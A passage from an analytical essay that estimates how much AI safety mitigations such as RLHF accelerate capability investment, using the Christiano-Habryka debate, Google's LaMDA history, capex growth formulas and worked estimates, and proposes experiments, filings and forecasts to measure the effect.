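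Commenting on that post, the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had built Sydney in a hurry, with some supervised training on sample conversations but no RLHF. Gwern later added that this had been confirmed, but a forum comment is weak evidence about a company's private training process. Habryka took Sydney as support for his position. He argued that if Sydney showed what the best alternative to RLHF could achieve, then RLHF was the difference between a product that could make money and one that could not.

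Even if Gwern was right, Sydney is a poor comparison for ChatGPT. It had a stronger underlying model, and it read web pages, which some users filled with text to steer it. It also seems to have had bad training data. One participant in the discussion with Christiano pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. A company that did supervised training well might therefore have produced something much better. Microsoft also did not have to abandon Bing's chatbot, which became Microsoft Copilot and is still available in 2026, although later changes may have fixed the worst of Sydney's behaviour.

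Another participant suggested that RLHF modestly improves a model's good answers but does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely based on the bad answers. This could reconcile much of what the two men observed. Christiano would have seen a small difference in ordinary use, while a company worried about its reputation could still have needed RLHF before it was willing to release anything.

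### What Google was waiting for

Google's history is better evidence than Sydney, because Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it fully. In 2022 it let the public try a restricted version of LaMDA in its AI Test Kitchen app. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that Google had restricted LaMDA because it had no complete version trained with RLHF. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google couldn't possibly have released it then.

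This supports Habryka on an important point, because the failure that RLHF reduces was apparently holding back a product at one of the richest AI companies in the world. It may not have been the only obstacle. Pichai also mentioned Google's high standards for quality and thought the company might have missed a signal from programmers, who could see the models improving faster than other users could. He has an obvious interest in describing a commercial defeat as caution, though his account fits Google's decision to restrict the app.

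Pichai's account also supports Christiano's view that others would have caught up. He told Cheeky Pint that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have released its chatbot about nine months later. In NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*, he put the delay at "maybe a few months" and said the product still had many issues. Google moved much faster after ChatGPT prompted the reported "code red", and announced a test version of Bard on 6 February 2023 (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

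If Google would otherwise have waited until the end of August, ChatGPT brought Bard forward by nearly seven months. That is a large effect on a product, but Google was already building better language models and using them in its search engine, so ChatGPT probably brought its research forward by much less. Google was also presumably planning to make its chatbot less toxic in the nine months between ChatGPT's release and the end of August, most likely with RLHF. Without RLHF, Google and OpenAI would both have needed another way to make their chatbots less toxic.

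RLHF spread among people who knew each other. Geoffrey Irving, who had started the larger effort to apply it to language models at OpenAI, moved to Alphabet's DeepMind. Two months before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind described a research chatbot trained partly with RLHF. Habryka was therefore wrong if he meant that only OpenAI and Anthropic had tried the method, but DeepMind isn't the independent example he asked for. It is unclear whether a company without such connections would have invented RLHF, but the method's low cost makes it likely that somebody would have found it or something similar soon after chatbots became valuable.

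### Investment after November 2022

Laurence (2026) reports in *ChatGPT a 4 ans* that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026. Its early growth had led Habryka to raise his estimate of its impact by half. Laurence also cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts companies' worldwide investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024 and about $582 billion in 2025. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that Alphabet's yearly capital spending had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion. These figures and Habryka's guess for 2023 may not count the same things, but $10 billion looks small compared with any of them.

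That makes Habryka's dollar figure seem too low, but it doesn't make his estimate in weeks more likely. Investment grew by $330 billion between 2024 and 2025, so if ChatGPT had only moved the whole path of investment forward by one month, it would have added about $27 billion to the 2025 total. Christiano could therefore be right about the weeks even if ChatGPT added far more than $10 billion.

The growth also had other causes. Laurence recalls that ChatGPT came out during a slump in technology shares, when high inflation and rising interest rates had pushed Nvidia and Meta down by around 70% at the worst point. Some of the later increase would probably have happened anyway as markets recovered. The investment also may not last. *ChatGPT turns four, but is the AI boom running out of steam?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a sell-off four years after ChatGPT's release as one sign of a broader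 reassessment of the case for investing in AI. If companies cut back sharply, ChatGPT will have brought some investment forward rather than added to the total.

### Whether a delay would have lasted

Christiano also argued that, even if RLHF did attract a lot of money, holding it back would have created an overhang, meaning unused room for fast progress that builds up during a delay. He expected that people would have underestimated AI for longer and spent less on it, then rushed to catch up once they saw what it could do. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said he would much rather have the first training runs for AI that transforms society cost $10 billion than $1 billion. With a hypothetical limit of $100 billion for a single run, spending could still grow tenfold from $10 billion, but a hundredfold from $1 billion.

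He also believed that most of the useful safety work would happen once researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so extra years with weak systems would be worth less than extra months later. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

How much of a delay the catch-up cancels depends on what limits the catch-up. Algorithms keep improving while investors stay away, and money can arrive within months. But chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, so companies that start building late may stay behind for a long time. The argument that catch-up cancels a delay is therefore stronger when only public attention is delayed and construction continues than when companies also stop building.

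ChatGPT's history can support either side. Language models improved for two years after GPT-3 while most people paid little attention, and the rush that followed looks like the end of an overhang. But investors spent less during those two years than they would have if they had known what the models could do, so any chip factories they would have ordered in 2021 were not there to make chips in 2023. An earlier ChatGPT might have made investment rise more gradually, but the industry would probably also have more computing power today.

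## How large the effect is beside existing growth in AI investment

Christiano and Habryka compared their estimates in weeks as well as dollars. Weeks are a useful unit because AI spending grows so fast that an extra $1 billion a year is less than a day's growth.

Suppose yearly spending grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it equals I₀e^(gt), where I₀ is spending today. A mitigation raises spending by a fraction x from now on, to (1 + x)I₀e^(gt). The higher path reaches each future level sooner by a time Δ for which (1 + x)e^(−gΔ) = 1, so

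Δ = ln(1 + x) / g

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capex for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, so g is ln 1.77, or 0.571. A 10% increase in capex therefore equals ln 1.10/0.571 = 0.167 years of growth, or 61 days. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate g is 1.609, and a 10% increase in computing power equals 22 days of growth.

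| Lasting increase | Time gained at 77% growth a year | Time gained at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 days | 2 days |
| 3% | 19 days | 7 days |
| 10% | 61 days | 22 days |
| 50% | 259 days | 92 days |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the increase lasts. If capex were 1% higher for one year and then returned to its old path, cumulative spending at the end of that year would be 2.8 days ahead of the old path, and a year later it would be 1.6 days ahead.

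### How reliable the growth rates are

Newer figures are close to the 77%. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capex by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In October, the companies forecast $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, or 76% to 80% growth. Epoch AI, which adds Oracle and counts only cash payments, finds growth of about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out. At 70%, a 1% increase equals seven days of growth instead of six.

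Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs, and expects developers to reach the longest worthwhile run, about nine months, by around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a 10% increase would equal 27 days of growth.

When growth is slower, a 1% increase in capex equals more days of growth. The five companies' operating cash flow has grown by only 23% a year. If they held capex growth to that rate, a 1% increase would equal 18 days of growth. So far they have instead borrowed to grow capex faster. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Bank of America expects the largest builders to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

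### From earlier spending to earlier capability

If spending reaches a given level a week sooner, a stronger model may arrive less than a week sooner, because researchers also need time to find better methods, and more money only partly speeds up that work.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the strongest case for a one-to-one link. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. They conclude that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of horizons, because both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. By their equations, a lasting increase in compute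 brings each horizon forward by the full ln(1 + x)/g, once algorithm quality has caught up, which takes some months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction on two families of models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests, but the gains levelled off for the largest models. They do not consider this decisive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, predicts a weaker link, in which limits on compute slow the growth of horizons "somewhat" and more work on algorithms makes up part of the loss.

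A scenario by the economist Li Gan gives a smaller gain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months between an AI that automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes, rather than estimates, that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The formula gives a gain of 25 days for 10% more compute from the start. Solving Gan's equations with that increase shows the period ending only 16 days earlier, because the extra compute speeds up only the research still to be done.

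Christiano's estimate implies a similar discount. He thought 2% to 5% more investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, while the formula gives 13 to 31 days at 77% growth. His estimate was a guess in an online discussion, and published estimates of this kind are rare. A discount of a third to a half seems reasonable, but nobody has measured it.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a mitigation brings AI developers an extra $5 billion of revenue a year. This is an invented figure, equal to about 4% of the combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. Suppose also that the developers reinvest half of it in capabilities, which is towards the upper end of what their accounts suggest, and that investors add $2 for each dollar reinvested, which is generous. Capability investment then rises by

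$5 billion × 0.5 × (1 + 2) = $7.5 billion

a year. That is about 1% of $725 billion, and if the increase keeps pace with the growth of capex, it is worth 6.6 days.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The high value for revenue is a one-sixth rise in sales, in line with the earlier ceiling on how many more European firms might adopt AI.

| Assumption | Starting value | Low value | Days gained | High value | Days gained |
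|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue a year | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.7 | $20 billion | 26 |
| Share reinvested | 50% | 20% | 2.6 | 60% | 7.9 |
| Outside money per dollar reinvested | $2 | −$1 | 0 | $2 | 6.6 |
| Growth of capex a year | 77% | 23% | 18 | 84% | 6.2 |

The result depends most on extra revenue, which can change it by a factor of 40, and least on the share reinvested. The effect can disappear if the developer responds to the extra revenue by raising less from investors.

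That last possibility is plausible for Anthropic, which probably has enough cash to pay for its next model without $5 billion of extra sales. It had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. In November 2026 it offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would bring in $56 billion to $62.5 billion before costs.

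### What to compare the money with

The choice of total matters even more, because most of the $725 billion isn't capability investment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A narrower total would include only what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing power for research. Counting half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 gives $25 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times. If each later quarter costs about $10 billion, as the third did, and about 70% of the year's total goes to research and internal use, Anthropic adds roughly $20 billion.

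The extra $7.5 billion raises this $45 billion total by 17%. At growth of three- to fourfold a year, that increase equals 41 to 51 days of growth. Without the outside money, the increase is $2.5 billion, which equals 14 to 18 days of growth.

The narrow total is more relevant to when stronger systems arrive, because these two companies build some of the strongest. But it leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, so it overstates the increase for the leading developers as a group. Using it also means assuming that the two companies can turn the money into research immediately. The wide total understates the increase, because it includes a lot of spending that has little to do with stronger models. A mitigation of this size could therefore be equivalent to anything from a few days to several weeks of existing growth in AI investment, before accounting for rivals and shortages.

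### Rivals, supply and overhang

Suppose a rival would have produced the same mitigation six months later and won the same customers. The mitigation then adds $2.5 billion of revenue once, instead of $5 billion every year, and increases capability investment by $3.75 billion. The four companies spent about $2.3 billion a day on capex in the third quarter, so $3.75 billion is 1.6 days of their spending. If capex keeps growing by 77% a year, the same sum will equal less than a day of spending a year later. It would pay for about a month of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing at the 2026 average, or ten days a year later if that spending triples.

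Six months is a plausible guess. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best freely downloadable models six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity. But that is a gap in capability, and rivals may copy a safeguard faster than they can train a model, especially if the safeguard's inventor publishes it.

Supply limits reduce the gain further. In the earlier example, 10% more spending bought only 1.9% to 4.9% more chips. At those rates, the gain would shrink from 1.6 days to between 0.3 and 0.8 days. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so money that arrives today can add little to next year's capacity. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion because capacity from outside suppliers arrived late. That cut is larger than the $3.75 billion the mitigation would have added.

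Supply can also jump. Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, partly because it moved to a more powerful design. But Broadcom had presumably arranged that production long before, so the jump is weak evidence that supply would rise as much after an unexpected increase in demand.

Overhang offsets part of any remaining effect. A developer that gets its money later can use methods discovered in the meantime and buy better chips. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, so the same money buys about 22% more computing power after a six-month wait. This makes up for part of the delay, but the developer has still gone six months without the chips.

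### When a safety problem has stopped the work

A mitigation can also save time directly by ending a pause in development. If a developer has halted a training run until it can control its agents, a mitigation that lets the run resume ten days sooner saves up to ten days, regardless of its effect on sales. That is more than the 6.6 days in the worked estimate that uses the wide total.

Rearranging the formula gives the lasting increase in spending that would gain as much time as a stoppage of D years loses, which is e^(gD) − 1. With OpenAI's spending on computing power at $50 billion and tripling each year, the 11 days of its second pause in 2026 equal an increase of 3.4%, or $1.7 billion a year. Three months equal 32%, or $16 billion a year. For a single developer, ending a long stoppage can therefore be worth more than almost any plausible increase in sales, but shortening a brief one by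 a few days is worth less than the $7.5 billion in the example.

A stoppage may delay the developer by less than its full length, because compute keeps growing while work is stopped. In Gan's scenario, a lab that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it goes back to using half, it catches up. By the same equations, a one-month stoppage delays the end by only 11 days if it comes at the start of the 18 months, but by nearly a month if it comes in the last month, when little time is left to catch up.

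A stoppage at one company may not hold back the industry either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a rival six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to overtake it, because four-fifths of the rival's progress at first comes from copying the leader. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. A clear leader that stops for two weeks therefore delays the strongest systems by up to two weeks. When several companies are level, as the leading American developers roughly were in 2026, one that stops may lose its place without delaying the strongest systems at all.

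A delayed release affects capability investment mostly by reducing the developer's revenue. Suppose a finished model would earn $10 billion a year, and a safety problem keeps it off the market for 60 days. The developer loses about $1.6 billion in revenue. Under the same assumptions about reinvestment and outside money, capability investment falls by about $2.5 billion, or roughly one day of the four companies' capex. But during the delay, the developer can still use the model for its own research and train its successor on the chips that would have served customers. The net effect on capabilities could even be positive for a while.

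### When the effect is large and when it is negligible

The effect through money is large only if unreliability is what keeps the system out of a big market, no rival is close to offering a substitute, and the developer can turn new money into chips. Toxic answers apparently kept Google's chatbot out of a huge market in 2022, but OpenAI had a substitute within months.

In an invented case that meets them better, banks refuse to let AI agents move money because the agents follow hidden instructions, and a developer finds a defence that nobody else could have matched for years. The defence brings in $40 billion a year. The developer reinvests half of that, and investors match each reinvested dollar, so capability investment rises by $40 billion a year. That is 5.5% of $725 billion, or 34 days of growth at the existing rate. The same amount would nearly double what OpenAI and Anthropic together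 spend on research computing, though supply could hardly keep up.

At the other extreme, suppose a fix is worth $200 million a year in sales and a rival ships the same fix a month later. The developer gains $17 million, reinvests about $8 million and attracts no outside money. The four companies spend $8 million on capex in five minutes. Most fixes are probably closer to this case than to the bank example, because every developer is working on the failures that trouble customers most. Customers also aren't waiting for any one fix before spending on AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% of the companies expected to raise it.

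A mitigation that changed the growth rate of investment would matter far more than one that raised its level once. If capex growth would otherwise fall from 77% to 23% for one year, preventing the fall would leave spending 44% higher. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that a lasting slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth from about 2028 would delay AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. These dates depend on a compute plan from 2025 and on the assumption that AI does not take over much of the research. That assumption looks weaker now because, according to Epoch AI, the market value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has been doubling roughly every month.

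Such a slowdown is conceivable because investors are nervous. PYMNTS reports that in November 2026, 52% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the largest builders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. But they were worried about whether the spending would pay off, and a single mitigation could keep growth from falling only if it changed that judgement across the whole industry.

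## Which measurements could detect the effect

The mitigation in the worked estimate brought in $5 billion of sales a year and raised AI investment by about 1%. Researchers could not detect an increase that small in yearly investment totals, which vary far too much for other reasons. They have a better chance if they test one step of the chain at a time, starting with customers because there are so many of them.

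### Counting years and counting customers

Suppose yearly growth in AI investment has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that it falls within 20 points of its average in about two years out of three. A mitigation adds 3 points. To plan a test, researchers first decide how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of observations they need is

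n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the effect. The two constants come from the bell curve: 95% of its values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, and 80% lie below a point 0.84 standard deviations above it. With σ = 20 and δ = 3, researchers need about 350 years of data.

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Sample Size Calculation* gives 33 observations for an effect half as large as the standard deviation, but here the effect is only 15% of the standard deviation, so detecting it would take about 350 yearly observations. Even those would be enough only if researchers already knew how fast investment would have grown without the mitigation. If they had to estimate that too, they would need about 700 years with the mitigation and 700 without. ChatGPT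 came out four years ago, and with four yearly observations a test of the same power could detect only an effect of 28 percentage points or more. Quarterly figures would add less information than their number suggests, because one boom or slump affects several quarters in a row.

Now suppose that a mitigation raises the share of customers who use an AI agent from 10% to 12%. To detect this, researchers need

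n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02²

or about 3,800 customers in each of two groups, one with the mitigation and one without. A large developer has that many. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. The customers have to decide independently, though. If the insurance broker sets one policy for its 2,000 employees, they count as one customer.

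Four designs could each test part of the chain.

| Design | What it tests | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or staggered access to a mitigation | Whether fewer failures widen use | Who had the mitigation and when, what they used the system for, what they paid | Developers and cloud companies |
| Customers with high and low losses, before and after an update | The same, without an experiment | Use by type of task, cost of a failure, contents of each update | Developers, their customers and services that route requests to many models |
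| Company records | Whether a safety result changed a spending plan | Dated versions of budgets and chip orders, with reasons | Developers, their boards and lenders |
| Forecasts recorded in advance | Whether a safety result changed expected investment | The same people's forecasts before and after the result | Analysts, investors and forecasting platforms |

### Giving some customers the mitigation first

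In the cleanest test, a developer gives two groups of customers the same model, so that capability is equal, and adds a safeguard for one group, chosen at random. Anthropic has shown that a developer can vary safeguards and capability separately, by testing old and new safeguards on its browser agent with both an older and a newer model. That test measured how often attacks succeeded, but a trial with customers could use the same four combinations to measure adoption.

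A developer that can't upgrade everyone at once could randomize the order. Anthropic opened its browser extension to subscribers in stages. Randomizing who got early access would have let it measure demand for the extension, but not for the extension's defences. Measuring demand for the defences would require giving both groups the extension and only one group the stronger defences.

Customers might object to going without a protection that already exists. Those who have it might not notice, because a fall in the success rate of attacks is hard to see in daily work. A developer could avoid both problems by protecting everyone and telling only a random group. Any difference in use between customers who were told and those who weren't would then come from reassurance alone.

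If 12% of one group and 10% of the other adopt the agent, that supports the early steps of the chain. With 3,800 customers in each group, the margin of error is about 1.3 points either way, so finding no difference would rule out a two-point rise but not a one-point rise. A small trial that finds no difference is hardly evidence against the claim.

Experiments in advertising suggest that revenue is a poor choice of measurement, even though it is closer to investment. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how an AI safeguard affects revenue. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The 95% confidence interval, the range of returns compatible with the data, was typically more than 100 percentage points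 wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 10% could therefore have lost 40% of its money or gained 60%. The standard deviation of a customer's purchases was often ten times the average purchase, so an informative experiment could easily require more than 10 million person-weeks (a person-week is one person observed for one week).

With spending that uneven, detecting a 20% rise in average revenue takes about 39,000 customers in each group, ten times as many as detecting the same proportional rise in adoption. AI developers may need even more. Five customers brought in about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). If those five paid equal amounts and the rest of the 11,900 shared the remaining revenue equally, the standard deviation would be 12 times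 the average, and each group would need about 58,000 customers. Researchers can reduce the number needed by leaving out the largest customers or comparing each customer's spending with its own past, but adoption is easier to measure.

*the fruit fly of organizational decision*, an online essay about advertising research, points out that it takes far more data to show that advertising earns back its cost than to show that it raises sales. Similarly, it probably takes far more data to show that a mitigation raises sales enough to leave money for new models than to show that it raises sales at all.

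### When users change what they ask for

Even a randomised trial can mislead if researchers measure the wrong outcome. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. Users ask one of two AI models to write a routine email. Both models produce a usable email 90% of the time, but the better model writes an excellent one 80% of the time and the weaker model only 10%. Users who get an excellent email return with a harder request, those who get an ordinary one make another routine request, and those who get an unusable one give up. On hard requests, the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker model 30%.

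Over the two rounds, the better model succeeds 81.1% of the time and the weaker one 86.65%, because users trust the better model with harder work. In the second round, the better model is 11.1 points behind. Li's method splits that gap into two parts. On the weaker model's mix of requests, the better model would have been 4.4 points ahead, but the harder mix lowers its success rate by 15.6 points.

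The users responded to better performance by handing over more demanding tasks. This change in requests makes it harder to compare models fairly, but it is the effect that researchers studying adoption want to measure. A trial of a mitigation should therefore record what people use the system for as well as how often it succeeds. The trial must also last long enough for users to retry tasks they have learned to avoid. Li notes that they may not try such a task on an improved model, so a short trial could find no effect even if the model now does the task well.

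### Separating reliability from capability

Developers seldom release a safeguard on its own. A new model usually fails less often and can do more, and it may come with a price cut. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, and the company cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. If sales rise after a release that combines these changes, any of the three could be the reason.

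Growth in existing accounts makes a before-and-after comparison even less useful. The Indian Express reports that by September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. That is growth of about 20% a month, so sales to existing customers would rise after almost any update, even one that had no effect on sales.

Part of the difficulty is one of definition. If an agent learns to fill in a form that used to defeat it, its failure rate falls, but most people would call that a gain in capability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to measure reliability separately from average success. One of their twelve measures is consistency. They run each task five times, find the share of runs p in which the agent succeeds, and average

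(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. Imagine two agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other has an 80% chance on every task, so on average over many runs it scores 0.36. A firm can give the first agent the tasks it has mastered, but it would have to check everything the second one does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on a more open-ended set of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This gives researchers some of the variation they need to look for two models with similar accuracy and prices but different consistency, and see which one customers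 choose.

AI revenue grew enormously over the same period, so these results are some evidence that consistency was not the main reason for that growth. They are weaker evidence about mitigations in general, because the tests did not include deliberate attacks and the models got better at obeying rules such as checking a customer's identity.

Researchers could also compare how an update affects different customers. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. An update that only improves reliability should therefore affect some customers much more than others, and the earlier adoption rule predicts which ones. Suppose customers don't check the work, each task saves them $10, and an update cuts the failure rate from 4% to 1%. Customers who lose less than $250 per failure were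 already using the system. Those who lose between $250 and $1,000 should start using it, and those who lose more should still not use it.

A new skill or a lower price would probably raise use in all three groups. If use rises by six points in the middle group and two points in each of the others, researchers can subtract two points as general growth and attribute the remaining four to reliability. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The claim gains support if use in the middle group jumps after reliability updates but not after updates that mainly add skills. If use always rises equally in all three groups, something other than reliability is probably responsible.

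The subtraction works only if the groups would otherwise have grown in parallel, which may be false. Tasks where failure causes large losses are often harder, so customers with those tasks might be drawn to a more capable model for its skill rather than its robustness. The result also depends on the scale used to measure growth. If use rises from 10% to 12% in one group and from 40% to 48% in another, both have grown by a fifth, but one gained two points and the other eight. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, ask customers about their losses before the update, and check that the groups grew in parallel in earlier months.

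Services that pass requests to many developers' models already have some of the data. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) sent through one such service, OpenRouter, tracked how long users stayed with each model. Most groups of users moved on, but a few early groups stayed even after newer models came out, apparently because their model was the first to do their job well enough. *State of AI* attributes part of this loyalty to the trouble of switching. If that is right, the second developer to fix a failure may win few customers even when its fix is just as good, and researchers who study only that developer would conclude that reliability hardly matters.

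Traffic is also a poor guide to income. Yeni Şafak reported that in August 2026, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text on Vercel, another platform for software developers, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money.

### Budgets, board papers and prospectuses

Customer data can't show what a developer does with its extra revenue. To find that out, researchers need to know what it planned to spend before a safety result, what it planned to spend afterwards and why its plans changed. Budgets and board papers would be the best source, but companies rarely publish them, so researchers would have to rely largely on prospectuses.

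Anthropic's prospectus shows what such a document can reveal. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that pretraining of the next frontier model would move from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

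This is good evidence that safety requirements can change the timing of training and the use of staff, both of which are part of capability investment. It is much weaker evidence about spending, because Anthropic has already committed to most of its computing capacity and smaller research projects continued during the delay. To show an effect on spending, a record would have to contain a larger or earlier order for training capacity, with the safety result given as the reason at the time. Unchanged plans after several surprising safety results, good and bad, would count against the claim.

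Prospectuses are also a lopsided source because they have to warn investors about what could go wrong. They are more likely to mention a safety problem that delayed training than a success that let the company order more chips. Many of the warnings are routine. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning that safety failures could reduce revenue is not evidence that they have.

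The categories may also be too broad. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) gives a single figure, $7.33 billion, for what Anthropic's computing cost in 2025, covering both training and running models. That figure could rise because of a larger training run or because Anthropic has more customers.

Comparing successive versions of a document helps to show when its contents changed. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares the company's first confidential draft with its later filings. The table of contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October, and was filled in by an amendment a week later. The article uses such changes to infer what regulators had asked about, but warns that some have other causes. Researchers could compare drafts written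 before and after a safety result to see whether spending plans changed, though those changes could also have other causes.

Another developer's plans are an imperfect comparison because an incident at one developer can affect the others too. The same spillovers distort studies of share prices. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

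### Forecasts made before the result

Forecasts can show whether a safety result changes how much people expect developers to spend, which matters because investors pay in advance. Researchers would ask analysts to predict a developer's spending on training for the next year, publish the safety result, and ask again. The answers, like share prices, would change only in response to the unexpected part of the news. For example, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic fell by only about 4% in prediction markets when its slower third-quarter growth became public. He attributes the small drop to people already knowing that its models had lost ground to rivals.

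Forecasters would normally learn about a new model's safety and its capabilities on the same day. To separate the two, researchers could show every forecaster the capability results but show only a randomly chosen half the safety results. If the changes in individual growth forecasts have a standard deviation of five percentage points (an invented figure), about 100 forecasters in each half, a realistic number, are enough to detect an average difference of two points.

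If the half of the forecasters who saw a good safety result raised their investment forecasts more than the other half did, that would support the claim that safety results change expected investment. Nearly identical answers from both halves, with a margin of error well below two points, would count against the claim. But the forecasters could all share the same mistaken theory of how developers behave, so researchers would also need to compare the forecasts with later spending.

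Conditional forecasts take less work to collect but are easier to misread. An analyst might expect a developer to spend $40 billion if its next model passes a safety test and $30 billion if it fails. The $10 billion gap is not necessarily the effect of passing, because a developer with more money may also be better at making its models safe.

Anthropic's delay could be used for such a study. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if its safety and security progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. In December, forecasters could record how much they expect Anthropic to spend in 2027, then update their forecasts after the decision. But Anthropic judges its own progress, so starting training in January could mean that the safeguards had improved or that the company had become less willing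 to wait. Unless it publishes the standard and the test results, forecasters will know when training starts but not whether a mitigation was the reason.
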